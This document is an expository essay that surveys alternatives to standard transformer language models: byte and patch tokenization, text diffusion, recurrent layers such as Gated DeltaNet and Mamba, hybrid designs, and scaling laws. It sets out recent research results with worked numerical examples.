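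The distinction may matter less for forecasting AGI than it sounds. A long proof of the kind AI models now produce in research mathematics might take 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, would finish such a proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raised the rate per step to 99.9%, the model would finish about 90% of the time. It could then do something that, for practical purposes, it couldn't do before, even though RL taught it no new steps.

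## Changing what the tokens are

The chain rule works however a text is divided, so an autoregressive model could in principle predict letters, words or whole sentences. Most language models use pieces that average about four letters. Critics blame these pieces for some of the models' stranger failures, and researchers have tried smaller units, larger units, and units determined by the network.

### Subword tokens

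The usual way to make tokens is *byte-pair encoding* (BPE). Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. BPE starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. In "the then thin", the most common pair is t and h, so "th" becomes a token. The next is "th" and e, so "the" becomes one too. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, which has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, averages 4.57 bytes of English per token.

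Longer tokens save computation, because the network runs once per token, but they hide spelling from the network. If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the network receives only their numbers in the vocabulary, say 8,412 and 19,077. Nothing in those numbers indicates that "straw" contains one r and "berry" two. The network has to learn each token's spelling from training text that happens to spell words out. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) cites experiments in which models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry".

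### Bytes grouped by difficulty

A model that predicts bytes sees every letter. Its loss is still cross-entropy, now over a vocabulary of 256. But loss per token no longer gives a fair comparison with a subword model, so researchers use

bits per byte = total loss in bits / number of bytes

If a subword model gives "berry" a probability of 1/32, its loss on that token is 5 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A byte model gets the same score if its probabilities for the five bytes multiply to 1/32. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) cites a finding by Schaeffer and Koyejo that a model with fewer bits per byte isn't necessarily better, so results on actual tasks matter too.

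The drawback of bytes is that the sequence becomes more than four times as long. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, avoid most of the cost by running the large network only once for each group of bytes, or *patch*. To decide where patches begin, a small model with 100 million parameters estimates the entropy of each next byte:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the 256 possible bytes v

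Entropy is high when many bytes could plausibly come next, and a new patch starts wherever entropy passes a threshold. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy to predict after the M, so the name can be a single patch. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, the large transformer processes the vectors, and a small decoder predicts the next patch byte by byte.

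Pagnoni and colleagues compared the largest Byte Latent Transformer, which had 8 billion parameters, with a Llama 3 model that they trained on the same data with the same amount of computing. The Byte Latent Transformer averaged 61.1% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and Llama 3 averaged 60.0%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers lowered the Byte Latent Transformer's entropy threshold at test time, which improved its scores but used more computing per answer.

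The differences were much larger on tests that used damaged text or involved manipulating letters. On a common-sense test with typing noise such as random capitals and missing letters, the byte model scored 64.3% and Llama 3 scored 56.9%. On CUTE, which tests how well models manipulate letters and words, the byte model scored 54.1% and Llama 3 scored 27.5%. However, the byte model was worse at some of CUTE's whole-word tasks, such as deleting a given word from a sentence.

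Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models of this type, with up to about 7 billion parameters, to find the best average patch length. For English, it was 3.7 bytes at one training budget and 3.3 bytes at a budget twenty times larger. BPE's average of 4.57 bytes is close to these, which helps explain why replacing BPE gains so little in English. The mismatch is larger in some other languages. In Hindi, the best length was about 8 bytes, but popular tokenizers make much shorter tokens.

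### Boundaries learned in training

The Byte Latent Transformer relies on a separate model to place its boundaries. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, designed a network, H-Net, that learns the boundaries along with everything else. H-Net computes a vector for each byte and compares it with the vector for the byte before. The score for starting a new chunk is

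p = ½ (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If they point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8, then p is 0.1 and the chunk continues. If the cosine is −0.2, then p is 0.6, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, and a new chunk begins.

Training adjusts the network in small steps, but a yes-or-no decision about where to cut doesn't change smoothly with them. H-Net handles this by blending uncertain chunks with earlier ones. When p is 0.6, the network uses 60% of the new chunk's vector and 40% of the running blend. The loss is next-byte cross-entropy plus a small penalty that keeps the number of chunks near a target. Without the penalty, the network could start a chunk at nearly every byte, which saves little computation, or hardly ever start one, which loses information.

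The largest comparison was with a BPE transformer of 1.3 billion parameters, using equal data and computing. The one-level H-Net averaged 56.2% on seven tests, against 55.5% for the transformer. A two-level version, which groups its chunks into larger chunks, reached 58.2%. The one-level network put most of its boundaries at spaces, so its chunks were roughly words. The gains were bigger in text without spaces. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two-level version scored 66.3% and the transformer 59.9%. These are good results, but the models are tiny by 2026 standards, and their lead might not hold with a thousand times the computing.

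Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bolmo* that all leading models still used subwords at the end of 2025, although byte models had outperformed subword models in many papers. They think this is because subword models improve too fast, through better data and training methods, for a byte model trained from scratch to keep up. They therefore converted an existing 7-billion-parameter subword model, Olmo 3, using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The converted model scored 75.1% on letter-level tests, up from 56.0%, and about one point higher on coding, but its maths score fell from 55.3% to 48.9%. Part of the gain on letters came from spelling exercises the researchers added to the training data, though Olmo 3 still scored lower after training on the same exercises.

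### Vectors that stand for several tokens

Other researchers have gone in the opposite direction, to units larger than a word. Meta's Large Concept Model predicts a sentence at a time. *The Future of AI* (2025) describes an encoder that turns each sentence into a vector, a core network that predicts the next vector, and a decoder that turns the prediction into text or speech. The encoder comes from *SONAR* (2023), which placed sentences from many languages in one vector space, so the same predicted vector can be decoded into different languages. Because this encoder is trained before the core network, it can't collapse as a JEPA encoder can.

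The ordinary loss can't be applied directly to whole sentences, because there is no list of all possible sentences to assign probabilities to. One alternative is to minimise the squared distance between the predicted sentence vector and the real one, but that rewards averages. If the next sentence is equally likely to be "yes", at +1, or "no", at −1, the best guess is 0, which means neither. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) keeps the ordinary loss by predicting a sentence vector, decoding it into tokens, and measuring the cross-entropy of those tokens. The paper presents this as a more efficient way to handle long texts and concedes that it adds no fundamentally new generative capabilities.

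*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter pieces of text. Its system, CALM, compresses four ordinary tokens into one vector and predicts the next vector, which cuts the number of steps to a quarter. Ten numbers per vector were enough to recover the four tokens, but a slightly wrong prediction could then decode to completely unrelated text. The researchers therefore used 128 numbers and added noise during training, after which the decoder got over 99.9% of tokens right even from a disturbed vector.

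CALM also solves the averaging problem. Its loss is

2 · E‖x − y‖ − E‖x′ − x″‖

where y is the real next vector, x, x′ and x″ are independent samples from the model, and E means the average. The first term falls when samples land near the real vector, and the second lowers the loss when samples differ from each other. Take the yes-or-no example again. A model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. A model that outputs +1 half the time and −1 the other half has a loss of 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so training favours it. This loss needs only samples, never a probability for each possible output. Shao and colleagues report that CALM performed comparably to strong subword models at a significantly lower computing cost.

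CALM and the Large Concept Model are still autoregressive, so if the first AGI worked like either of them, the recipe reading would be true.

### Images, sound and actions

To turn a picture into tokens, a developer can cut it into small squares and match each square to the nearest entry in a learned list of, say, 8,192 patterns. The entry's number is the token. The same method works for short slices of sound. For a robot, the developer can divide the range of each joint into steps. With 256 steps over 180 degrees, an angle of 45 degrees becomes step 64. Cross-entropy then works exactly as it does for text, but rounding loses some detail. Where it loses too much, a transformer can pass its internal state to a small network that generates continuous values. Shao and colleagues adapted CALM from image and audio models that do this.

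Subwords can't represent a picture, so it makes little sense to compare them with these tokens at equal compute. These tokens do add abilities, since a text-only model can't process an image of a chart or control a robot arm.

A model can also take in images without predicting them, which avoids the difficulty LeCun raised about details such as the texture of a carpet. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models that take images as input but write only text. At 3 billion parameters, the version that wrote bytes scored 42.4% on a test of reading text in pictures, compared with 34.7% for the subword version.

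### Text diffusion

Text diffusion models keep ordinary tokens but drop the left-to-right order. In training, a program hides a randomly chosen share of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write an answer, the network starts with a row of masks and predicts every position at once. It keeps the most probable predictions, leaves the rest masked, and repeats. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* gives the example of a 2,000-token answer that takes 64 rounds instead of 2,000 separate steps.

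Filling in several positions at once can cause mistakes. Say two masked words are "Hong Kong" half the time and "New York" the other half. If the network fills both positions independently, half of its answers will be "Hong York" or "New Kong". Filling one position at a time avoids this, and the chain rule still applies even though the order is unusual.

LLaDA, from 2025, scaled diffusion language models to 8 billion parameters, and its developers reported that it was competitive with Llama 3 at the same size. It uses the Llama 3 design, except that each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The same research group had estimated that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training computation as an autoregressive one to reach the same loss, which made the approach look impractical.

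In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check that figure. With the old scoring method, they got a similar multiple, 17.8. But that method averages over random orders of filling in the tokens, and no one uses diffusion models that way. When they scored the same models in the order the models actually fill in tokens, the multiple fell to 12.8.

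The rest of the improvement came mostly from *block diffusion*, which divides the text into short blocks and writes them from left to right, but fills in the tokens within each block by diffusion. A block diffusion model can keep finished blocks in a KV cache, as an ordinary transformer does. Wang, He and colleagues also gave the finished text and the current block separate sets of layers. With both changes, the multiple was 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 with blocks of 8, and 3.0 with blocks of 4, so a diffusion model takes less compute to train the more autoregressive it is.

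Nearly all large diffusion models now use blocks. The 2026 models that Wang, He and colleagues list include Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion (32 tokens per block), Nemotron-TwoTower (16), and SDAR and FLARE (4 each). Open models of this type are reported to be about 2.5 times as fast as similar autoregressive models at comparable accuracy, but none of these four is among the leading systems of 2026. Diffusion may look better if labs run short of text before chips, because diffusion models eventually overtook autoregressive ones in experiments that trained repeatedly on the same limited data.

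Diffusion doesn't combine well with bytes. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) found that switching from subwords to bytes hurts diffusion models more than autoregressive ones, and that the gap persists as models grow. This is probably because random masking leaves scattered letters, which make it hard to work out the words.

A block diffusion AGI would fit the recipe reading if a "piece" can be a block of tokens, which seems reasonable. If the first AGI used full diffusion over the whole text, the recipe reading would be false as stated, even if the model trained on the same GPUs and data. That would not support the no-transformer reading either, since LLaDA and most models like it are transformers.

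### Whether new tokens bring new abilities

For text, the best candidate for a new ability is spelling, which subword tokens make harder but not impossible. In experiments by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a byte model with 3 billion parameters scored 99.9% on CUTE, while a subword model of the same size scored 80.8%. A subword model with 200 million parameters scored 69.9%, so larger models learn more spelling even when their tokens don't show individual letters. A model that reasons in a chain of thought can also write a word out letter by letter before counting its letters.

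The same experiments suggest why byte models sometimes do better overall. Measured in bits per byte, they predicted text better than subword models of the same size, but worse when both used the same amount of computation. A byte model runs its layers about four times as often on the same text. Passing each token through a subword model's layers four times closed most of the gap. The byte models' advantage therefore came largely from extra computation, which a designer can add without changing the tokens.

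The byte model also formed something like subwords internally. When it copied a string of words with the spaces removed, its middle layers repeatedly attended to a few positions near the ends of words. The researchers then made 7 of its 28 layers work on groups of about four bytes, without retraining, and the model performed nearly as well as before. The same change made the subword model, whose tokens are already groups of bytes, perform much worse.

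So far, new units for text have mostly reduced the compute models need, improved their handling of typos and made them fairer to languages that BPE splits badly. Image and action tokens do more because they let a model use kinds of data it otherwise couldn't. None of these results suggests that subwords are keeping current models from reaching AGI, and a lab that replaced them with bytes, chunks or vectors would still be following the recipe.

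## How recurrent layers replace attention

A lab can also keep its tokens and change the layers that connect them, usually because attention takes so much computation. Attention compares each token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, so a text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and one ten times as long takes about 50 million, or a hundred times as many.

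The KV cache grows only in proportion to the text, but it takes up memory on the chip while the model writes, and the layer rereads it for every new token. An attention layer usually consists of several *heads*, which do the calculation side by side with their own queries, keys and values. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the memory that different layers need at 32,768 tokens. With 32 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, one attention layer stores 32,768 × 32 × 128 × 2, or about 268 million numbers. At two bytes each, that is 512 MiB (one MiB is about a million bytes). A model with 32 such layers would need 16 GiB for the cache of a single text.

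Many models use *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. With 8 sets instead of 32, the cache shrinks to 128 MiB per layer. A sliding window restricts each token's attention to the last 4,096 tokens, so the layer needs only 16 MiB but loses access to anything older. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that Merrill and colleagues chose for their model, needs 1.05 MiB. At a million tokens, the grouped-query cache would take about 4 GiB per layer, while Gated DeltaNet would still need 1.05 MiB.

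### From a running sum to the delta rule

The simplest recurrent layer is linear attention, whose memory S is a running sum of vₜkₜᵀ over the tokens so far. If keys and values have d numbers each, S has d² entries. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) counts d² + d entries, because the version that keeps attention's normalization also stores a running sum of the keys.

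This layer never removes anything from its memory, which can cause errors when a fact changes. Suppose a story mentions that Ana has 10 coins and Ben has 20, and later that Ana has 50. Let the key for Ana be (1, 0) and the key for Ben (0, 1). After the first two facts, the memory is (10, 20). The third adds 50 at Ana's key, which makes it (60, 20). A query for Ana now returns 60 instead of 50.

One remedy is to fade the old memory before each write:

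Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with αₜ between 0 and 1

If a layer multiplies its memory by a constant α of 0.99 at each token, 37% of an item is left after 100 tokens. Mamba instead computes the decay from the current token, so the model can learn what to keep. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) describes how Mamba-2 does this. The layer computes a step size Δ from the token, multiplies the old memory by e^(aΔ), where a is a learned negative number, and adds the new information scaled by Δ. If a is −1, a Δ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the memory and adds almost nothing from the token, while a Δ of 3 keeps only 5% and adds much more.

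But the gate in Mamba-2 multiplies everything in a head's memory by the same factor, α. If α is 0.5 when Ana's number of coins changes, the memory becomes (5, 10) + (50, 0) = (55, 10). Ana's figure is now closer to the truth, but Ben's has become wrong.

The *delta rule*, which *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) traces back to 1960, is more precise. The layer reads the old value at the current key, subtracts it, and writes the new one in its place:

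Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The key has length 1, the part in brackets is the old value, and β sets how much of that value to replace. The old value at Ana's key is 10, so with β = 1 the layer subtracts 10 and adds 50 there.

| Update rule | Memory after the third fact | Coins read for Ana | Coins read for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum | (60, 20) | 60 | 20 |
| Decay, α = 0.5 | (55, 10) | 55 | 10 |
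| Delta rule, β = 1 | (50, 20) | 50 | 20 |

*Gated DeltaNet* combines the delta rule with decay:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged, and the term after it does the same subtraction as before. The delta rule replaces one item at a time, while the gate α can clear the whole memory at once, for example when the text moves to a new topic.

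*Kimi Delta Attention* gives each column, or channel, of the memory its own gate instead of using a single gate for all of them. With gates of 1 and 0.5, the memory (50, 20) fades to (50, 10) before the next write, so the layer can keep Ana's coins while it forgets Ben's. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Qwen models use Gated DeltaNet, and that recent models from the companies behind Kimi and GLM use Kimi Delta Attention. All of these updates are linear in the old memory, which matters for training them on GPUs.

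### What a fixed memory can hold

The delta rule got both answers right because the keys for Ana and Ben are perpendicular. With two numbers per key, no third key can be perpendicular to both. Suppose Cara enters the story with 30 coins and the key (0.6, 0.8). The old value at her key is 0.6 × 50 + 0.8 × 20 = 46, so the layer corrects it by −16 and the memory becomes (40.4, 7.2). Cara's figure is now correct at 30, but Ana's has dropped from 50 to 40.4 and Ben's from 20 to 7.2. *Triadic Linear Attention* points out that gates and the delta rule only make better use of the space. Beyond a certain number, the items must interfere with each other, though they blur gradually rather than vanish all at once.

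Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that, whatever its update rule, a recurrent model needs memory that grows in proportion to the length of the random text it copies. For example, a memory of 10 bits has 1,024 possible states, but there are 4,096 strings of twelve zeros and ones, so a model that reads each string into that memory can repeat at most a quarter of them correctly. A transformer with two layers can copy very long strings because its cache grows with the text. It finds the earlier place where the last few tokens occurred and outputs the token that followed them.

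Jelassi and colleagues note that this limit can be high in practice. A memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers has enough bits for 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same count, the 1.05 MiB Gated DeltaNet layer has enough for more than 500,000. But recurrent models performed poorly long before they ran out of bits. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent models. A Mamba model trained on strings of up to 50 letters fell to zero accuracy on strings only slightly longer. Pretrained Mamba models were also worse than transformers of similar size at finding a number in a phone book placed in the prompt, although they predicted ordinary text better.

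Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, used lists of random key-value pairs to test whether the memory is too small or the models fail to use it. The models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers of memory, so a memory of 1,024 numbers held about 32 pairs. Adding parameters without enlarging the memory hardly helped. A network using the delta rule, with as much memory as one layer of the paper's language models, retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. If a similar ratio holds at larger sizes, the Gated DeltaNet layer in *Olmo Hybrid*, which stores about 553,000 numbers, could hold around 15,000 pairs, which is a lot but far fewer than the raw count of bits allows.

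Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach models to use this capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a DeltaNet language model with about 340 million parameters a passage of 2,048 tokens and tested how well it predicted each token of a second copy. It got 56% right, compared with 95.4% for a model with softmax attention. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, it did hardly better than if it had never seen the passage. After training on copying, it got 99.8% right at that length with the same memory. (Its predictions of ordinary text became much worse.)

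The likely reason is that ordinary text gives little practice at exact recall. Only 1.7% of the tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample of web text completed a rare two-token phrase that had already appeared in the same passage. On these tokens, the recurrent models' loss was 0.17 to 0.32 bits higher than the softmax model's, and on the rest the models were nearly equal. The researchers then repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant context. When they made both changes during the last fifth of training, the recurrent models' average score for extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points, though the models became slightly worse at general prediction. The recall problem therefore looks more like a training problem than a hard limit for passages of a few thousand tokens, but there is a hard limit when the model must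 reproduce a million tokens exactly.

Better training also doesn't let a recurrent layer select earlier items as sharply as softmax attention does. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) prove that when a prediction task requires finding the relevant earlier item by its content, a broad class of recurrent models needs exponentially more width than softmax attention to do equally well. Attention can pick the best match from stored tokens when the query arrives, but a recurrent layer must already have kept all the candidates distinct in its memory. If the relevant item is always a fixed distance back, however, the recurrent model needs less memory than attention.

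### Why attention loses track of changes

Attention has trouble with a different kind of task. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives the example of five balls in a row and a list of instructions such as "swap balls 1 and 3" and then "swap balls 3 and 5". The task is to work out where ball 5 ends up. A person would keep the current arrangement in mind and change it at each swap. An attention layer can look up any swap in the list, but the answer depends on applying all of them in order, which looking them up doesn't do.

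A network of many layers can still combine the swaps in parallel. One layer could merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, the next could merge pairs of those, and so on. This takes 10 layers for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Longer lists therefore need more layers, but a transformer has a fixed number.

Complexity theorists describe this difference with two classes of problems. *TC⁰* contains the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input. Each gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a power of the input length. *NC¹* allows a few more rounds each time the input length doubles, but its gates take only two inputs each. NC¹ includes all of TC⁰. Tracking the five balls is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so it lies outside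 TC⁰ unless the two classes are equal, which most researchers doubt.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed limited precision for the numbers inside the network, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than any real model has. Merrill and Sabharwal also warned that the result applies only to sufficiently long inputs. With the pairing method, a few dozen layers might be enough for any list of swaps that a person would write, but in experiments training usually doesn't find such a method.

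Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. This was true of the first recurrent layers that replaced attention. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4 are also confined to TC⁰, even though they have a memory that they update at every token. In their experiments, neither learned to track the rearrangements with a fixed number of layers, while an older recurrent network with a nonlinear update learned to do so with one. The result of a series of swaps depends on their order, but Mamba's gates only shrink each number in the memory, and multiplying by 0.9 and then 0.5 gives the same result as multiplying in the reverse order.

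### A memory that changes sign

The simplest tracking problem is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A recurrent layer can track this with a single number that starts at 1, if each 1 in the string multiplies it by −1 and every other token multiplies it by 1. The final number is −1 if the count is odd and 1 if it is even.

An update's *eigenvalues* are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the memory along particular directions. When the memory is one number, the eigenvalue is the multiplier. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) that a linear recurrent model can't track parity at every length if all its eigenvalues are zero or positive. Suppose each flip multiplies the memory by 0.5 and adds 1. Starting from 0, the memory goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches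 2. After enough flips, rounding makes successive values identical, so the model can't tell whether the number of flips is odd or even.

A negative multiplier also has to be close to −1. With −0.5, the number shrinks to about a millionth of its original size after 20 flips. With −0.99, it lasts longer, but after 1,000 flips it has shrunk to about 0.00004 of its original size.

Mamba's multiplier, e^(aΔ) with a negative a, lies between 0 and 1. In the delta rule, the multiplier along the current key is 1 − β, which also can't be negative if β stays between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues allow negative multipliers by letting β go up to 2. A β of 0 keeps the old value at the key, 1 erases it, and 2 reverses its sign.

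This small change lets the layer swap two items. Suppose the memory is (10, 20), the key is (1, −1)/√2, and the layer writes nothing new. With β = 1, the memory becomes (15, 15), and the difference between Ana and Ben is gone. With β = 2, it becomes (20, 10), so Ana and Ben have exchanged coins. A layer that can swap any two items can follow the five balls. Grazzi and colleagues also pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with this extension, and training remained stable.

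Counting in threes is harder because two signs can't represent three states. It requires a rotation, such as a third of a full turn at each step. Mamba-3 rotates pairs of numbers in its memory by an angle that depends on the token. Liang and Song report that Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity and 95% on counting in threes, while Mamba-2 scored 4% and nearly 0%, on a scale where guessing scores roughly zero. A version of Mamba-3 that rotated by the same angle at every token scored 4% on parity. Siems and colleagues found that Kimi Delta Attention can also rotate its memory if its gates can be negative and β can reach 2, because two reflections make a rotation.

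These results show what a layer can represent, but a trained layer is never perfectly accurate. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) proves that a linear update can't correct small errors in the part of the memory that distinguishes one state from another. An ordinary computer corrects such errors by restoring each voltage to the level for 0 or 1. A linear layer can't do this, because any update that shrinks the errors also shrinks the differences between the states. In the paper's experiments, linear models failed once their accumulated error exceeded the gap between states, while models with a nonlinear update kept tracking the state on sequences far longer than those they were trained on. A pure recurrent model with a linear update may therefore lose track of the state on very long tasks, even ones it could do in theory.

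### What hybrids add

A hybrid can use attention to look things up and recurrent layers to track changes. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) hypothesizes that attention should help most when the next token copies something earlier, and recurrence when the next token depends on a series of updates in order. Lindqvist and Orvieto's results on repeated phrases fit the prediction about attention.

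Code often requires both state tracking and recall. Suppose a program contains a long list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list. It swaps the variables' values many times, then reads the bit at the first variable's final position. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues call this task *state-based recall*. They prove that a hybrid of idealised attention and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can solve it at any length. They also prove that a transformer can't if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and that a purely recurrent model can't because its memory is too small for the list. The hybrid's recurrent layers work out the first variable's final position, and attention then fetches the bit. Alternatively, attention can fetch all five bits first, and the recurrent layers can then swap them.

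Merrill and colleagues trained small models on this task and its two parts. The hybrid stayed close to perfect on all three. On lists of 128 bits, the pure recurrent model got only 68% of simple lookups right, where guessing would get 50%. A list that short fits in eight 16-bit numbers, so the model presumably had enough memory but didn't learn to do the lookups. When they restricted the hybrid to positive eigenvalues, its score on the combined task with 128 swaps fell to 57%. This matters for real models because, according to the paper, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear don't use the negative-eigenvalue extension.

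The researchers built state-based recall by combining a task that one design can't do with a task that the other can't do, so it isn't too surprising that a hybrid does better. A more informative theorem in the paper covers models given extra blank tokens after the input, which provide more room to compute. With enough blanks, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹, including working out whether a deeply nested logical formula is true, while a transformer with blanks can only solve problems in TC⁰. The proof uses a 1986 result that any problem in NC¹ can be translated into a series of swaps of five objects. The hybrid's attention layers do the translation, and its recurrent layers do the swaps.

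Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, compares how many intermediate tokens each design needs. In Steifer's task, the model reads a string of bits and then a position, and must output 1 if exactly one of two things is true: the bit at that position is 1, or the number of ones in the whole string is odd. For the string 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the number of ones is 3, so the answer is 1. If the numbers inside the network have a fixed precision, as they do on real chips, then:

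- a hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers needs no intermediate tokens;
- a pure attention model of fixed depth needs a number of them that grows as a power of the input length;
- a pure Gated DeltaNet model whose memory has fewer bits than roughly the length of the string fails however many it writes.

Unlike the claim that transformers can't do state-based recall, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture about complexity classes.

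Hybrids have limits as well. Some questions need two lookups in a row, such as finding Ana's employer in one table and then the employer's address in another. The size of a network with one attention layer and no recurrence must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of entries in each table. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that with recurrent layers around the attention layer, the size must still grow at least as fast as √n. The paper leaves open whether this much slower growth would be enough. A second attention layer can do the second lookup, so this limit mainly affects hybrids with almost no attention.

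### Chain of thought and outside memory

Chain of thought gets transformers past the tracking limit. In the five-ball example, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap to the last arrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much slightly idealised transformers gain from different numbers of intermediate tokens. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the tokens add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track any system with a fixed number of states. If it can grow as any power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026)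 adds that with no cap on the number of tokens, a transformer can simulate any computer program.

Writing out the arrangement after each swap takes time. At five tokens per arrangement, a transformer needs 5,000 tokens to track 1,000 swaps, while a recurrent layer with negative eigenvalues would need none. But the leading models already write long chains of thought, so the tracking limit gives little reason to think that transformers can't reach AGI. It is a better reason to think that some recurrence would make them cheaper to run.

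Chain of thought helps less with the recall limit. It gives a pure recurrent model more steps but can't recover text that its memory has already lost, which is why Steifer's third model fails however many tokens it generates. Putting the question first can help. If the position comes before the string of bits, the model only has to store the position, count up to it, and track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Repeating the whole prompt works for a similar reason, since the question then comes before the second copy of the text.

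A pure recurrent model could also keep the text in a file and search or reread it when needed. The file can grow without limit while the model's own memory stays the same size, and the model needs no softmax attention. Each lookup takes extra tokens and time, and the model has to know what to search for. Skilled people also work this way. Few could recite a ten-page contract after one reading, so they go back to it when they need to. If a whole system with notes and tools can count as AGI, the recall limit doesn't refute the necessity reading. If the model has to hold everything itself, its memory must grow with the amount it has to remember exactly, and it then loses much of its efficiency advantage over attention.

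## How well models with little or no attention scale

A layer that does well in proofs and small tests could still make a poor large language model. To predict how a design will do at larger sizes, researchers train a series of small models and fit a *scaling law*, a curve that relates a model's error to its size, data and computing power. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here L is the prediction loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. If β is 0.22, training on ten times as many tokens shrinks the last term, B/D^β, by 40%. If two designs differ only in B, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's data to reach the same loss. If they differ in β, that multiple grows with scale, and the worse design eventually needs an impractical amount of data.

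### LSTMs and the first Mamba models

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted early scaling curves to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. For a given number of parameters, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

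Replacing attention mattered more. The researchers also trained LSTMs, the standard recurrent language models before the transformer. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, even though the passages were only 1,024 tokens long.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much more computation an LSTM needs than a modern transformer to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. If the curves continue to the computing budgets of 2017, the factor is about 77. The LSTM therefore seems to have a worse scaling exponent, which no constant-factor advantage could offset as computation grows. But these LSTMs had a single layer and at most 20.5 million parameters, and the study left out newer recurrent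 designs, so it is evidence against LSTMs more than against recurrence in general.

RWKV and Mamba, both from 2023, use recurrent layers that GPUs can train in parallel, and for a while it seemed that language models might not need full attention. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, writes in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that this first wave of models didn't last. He writes that they were hard to implement and train, open-source tools supported them poorly, and they "fell over a bit when scaled up".

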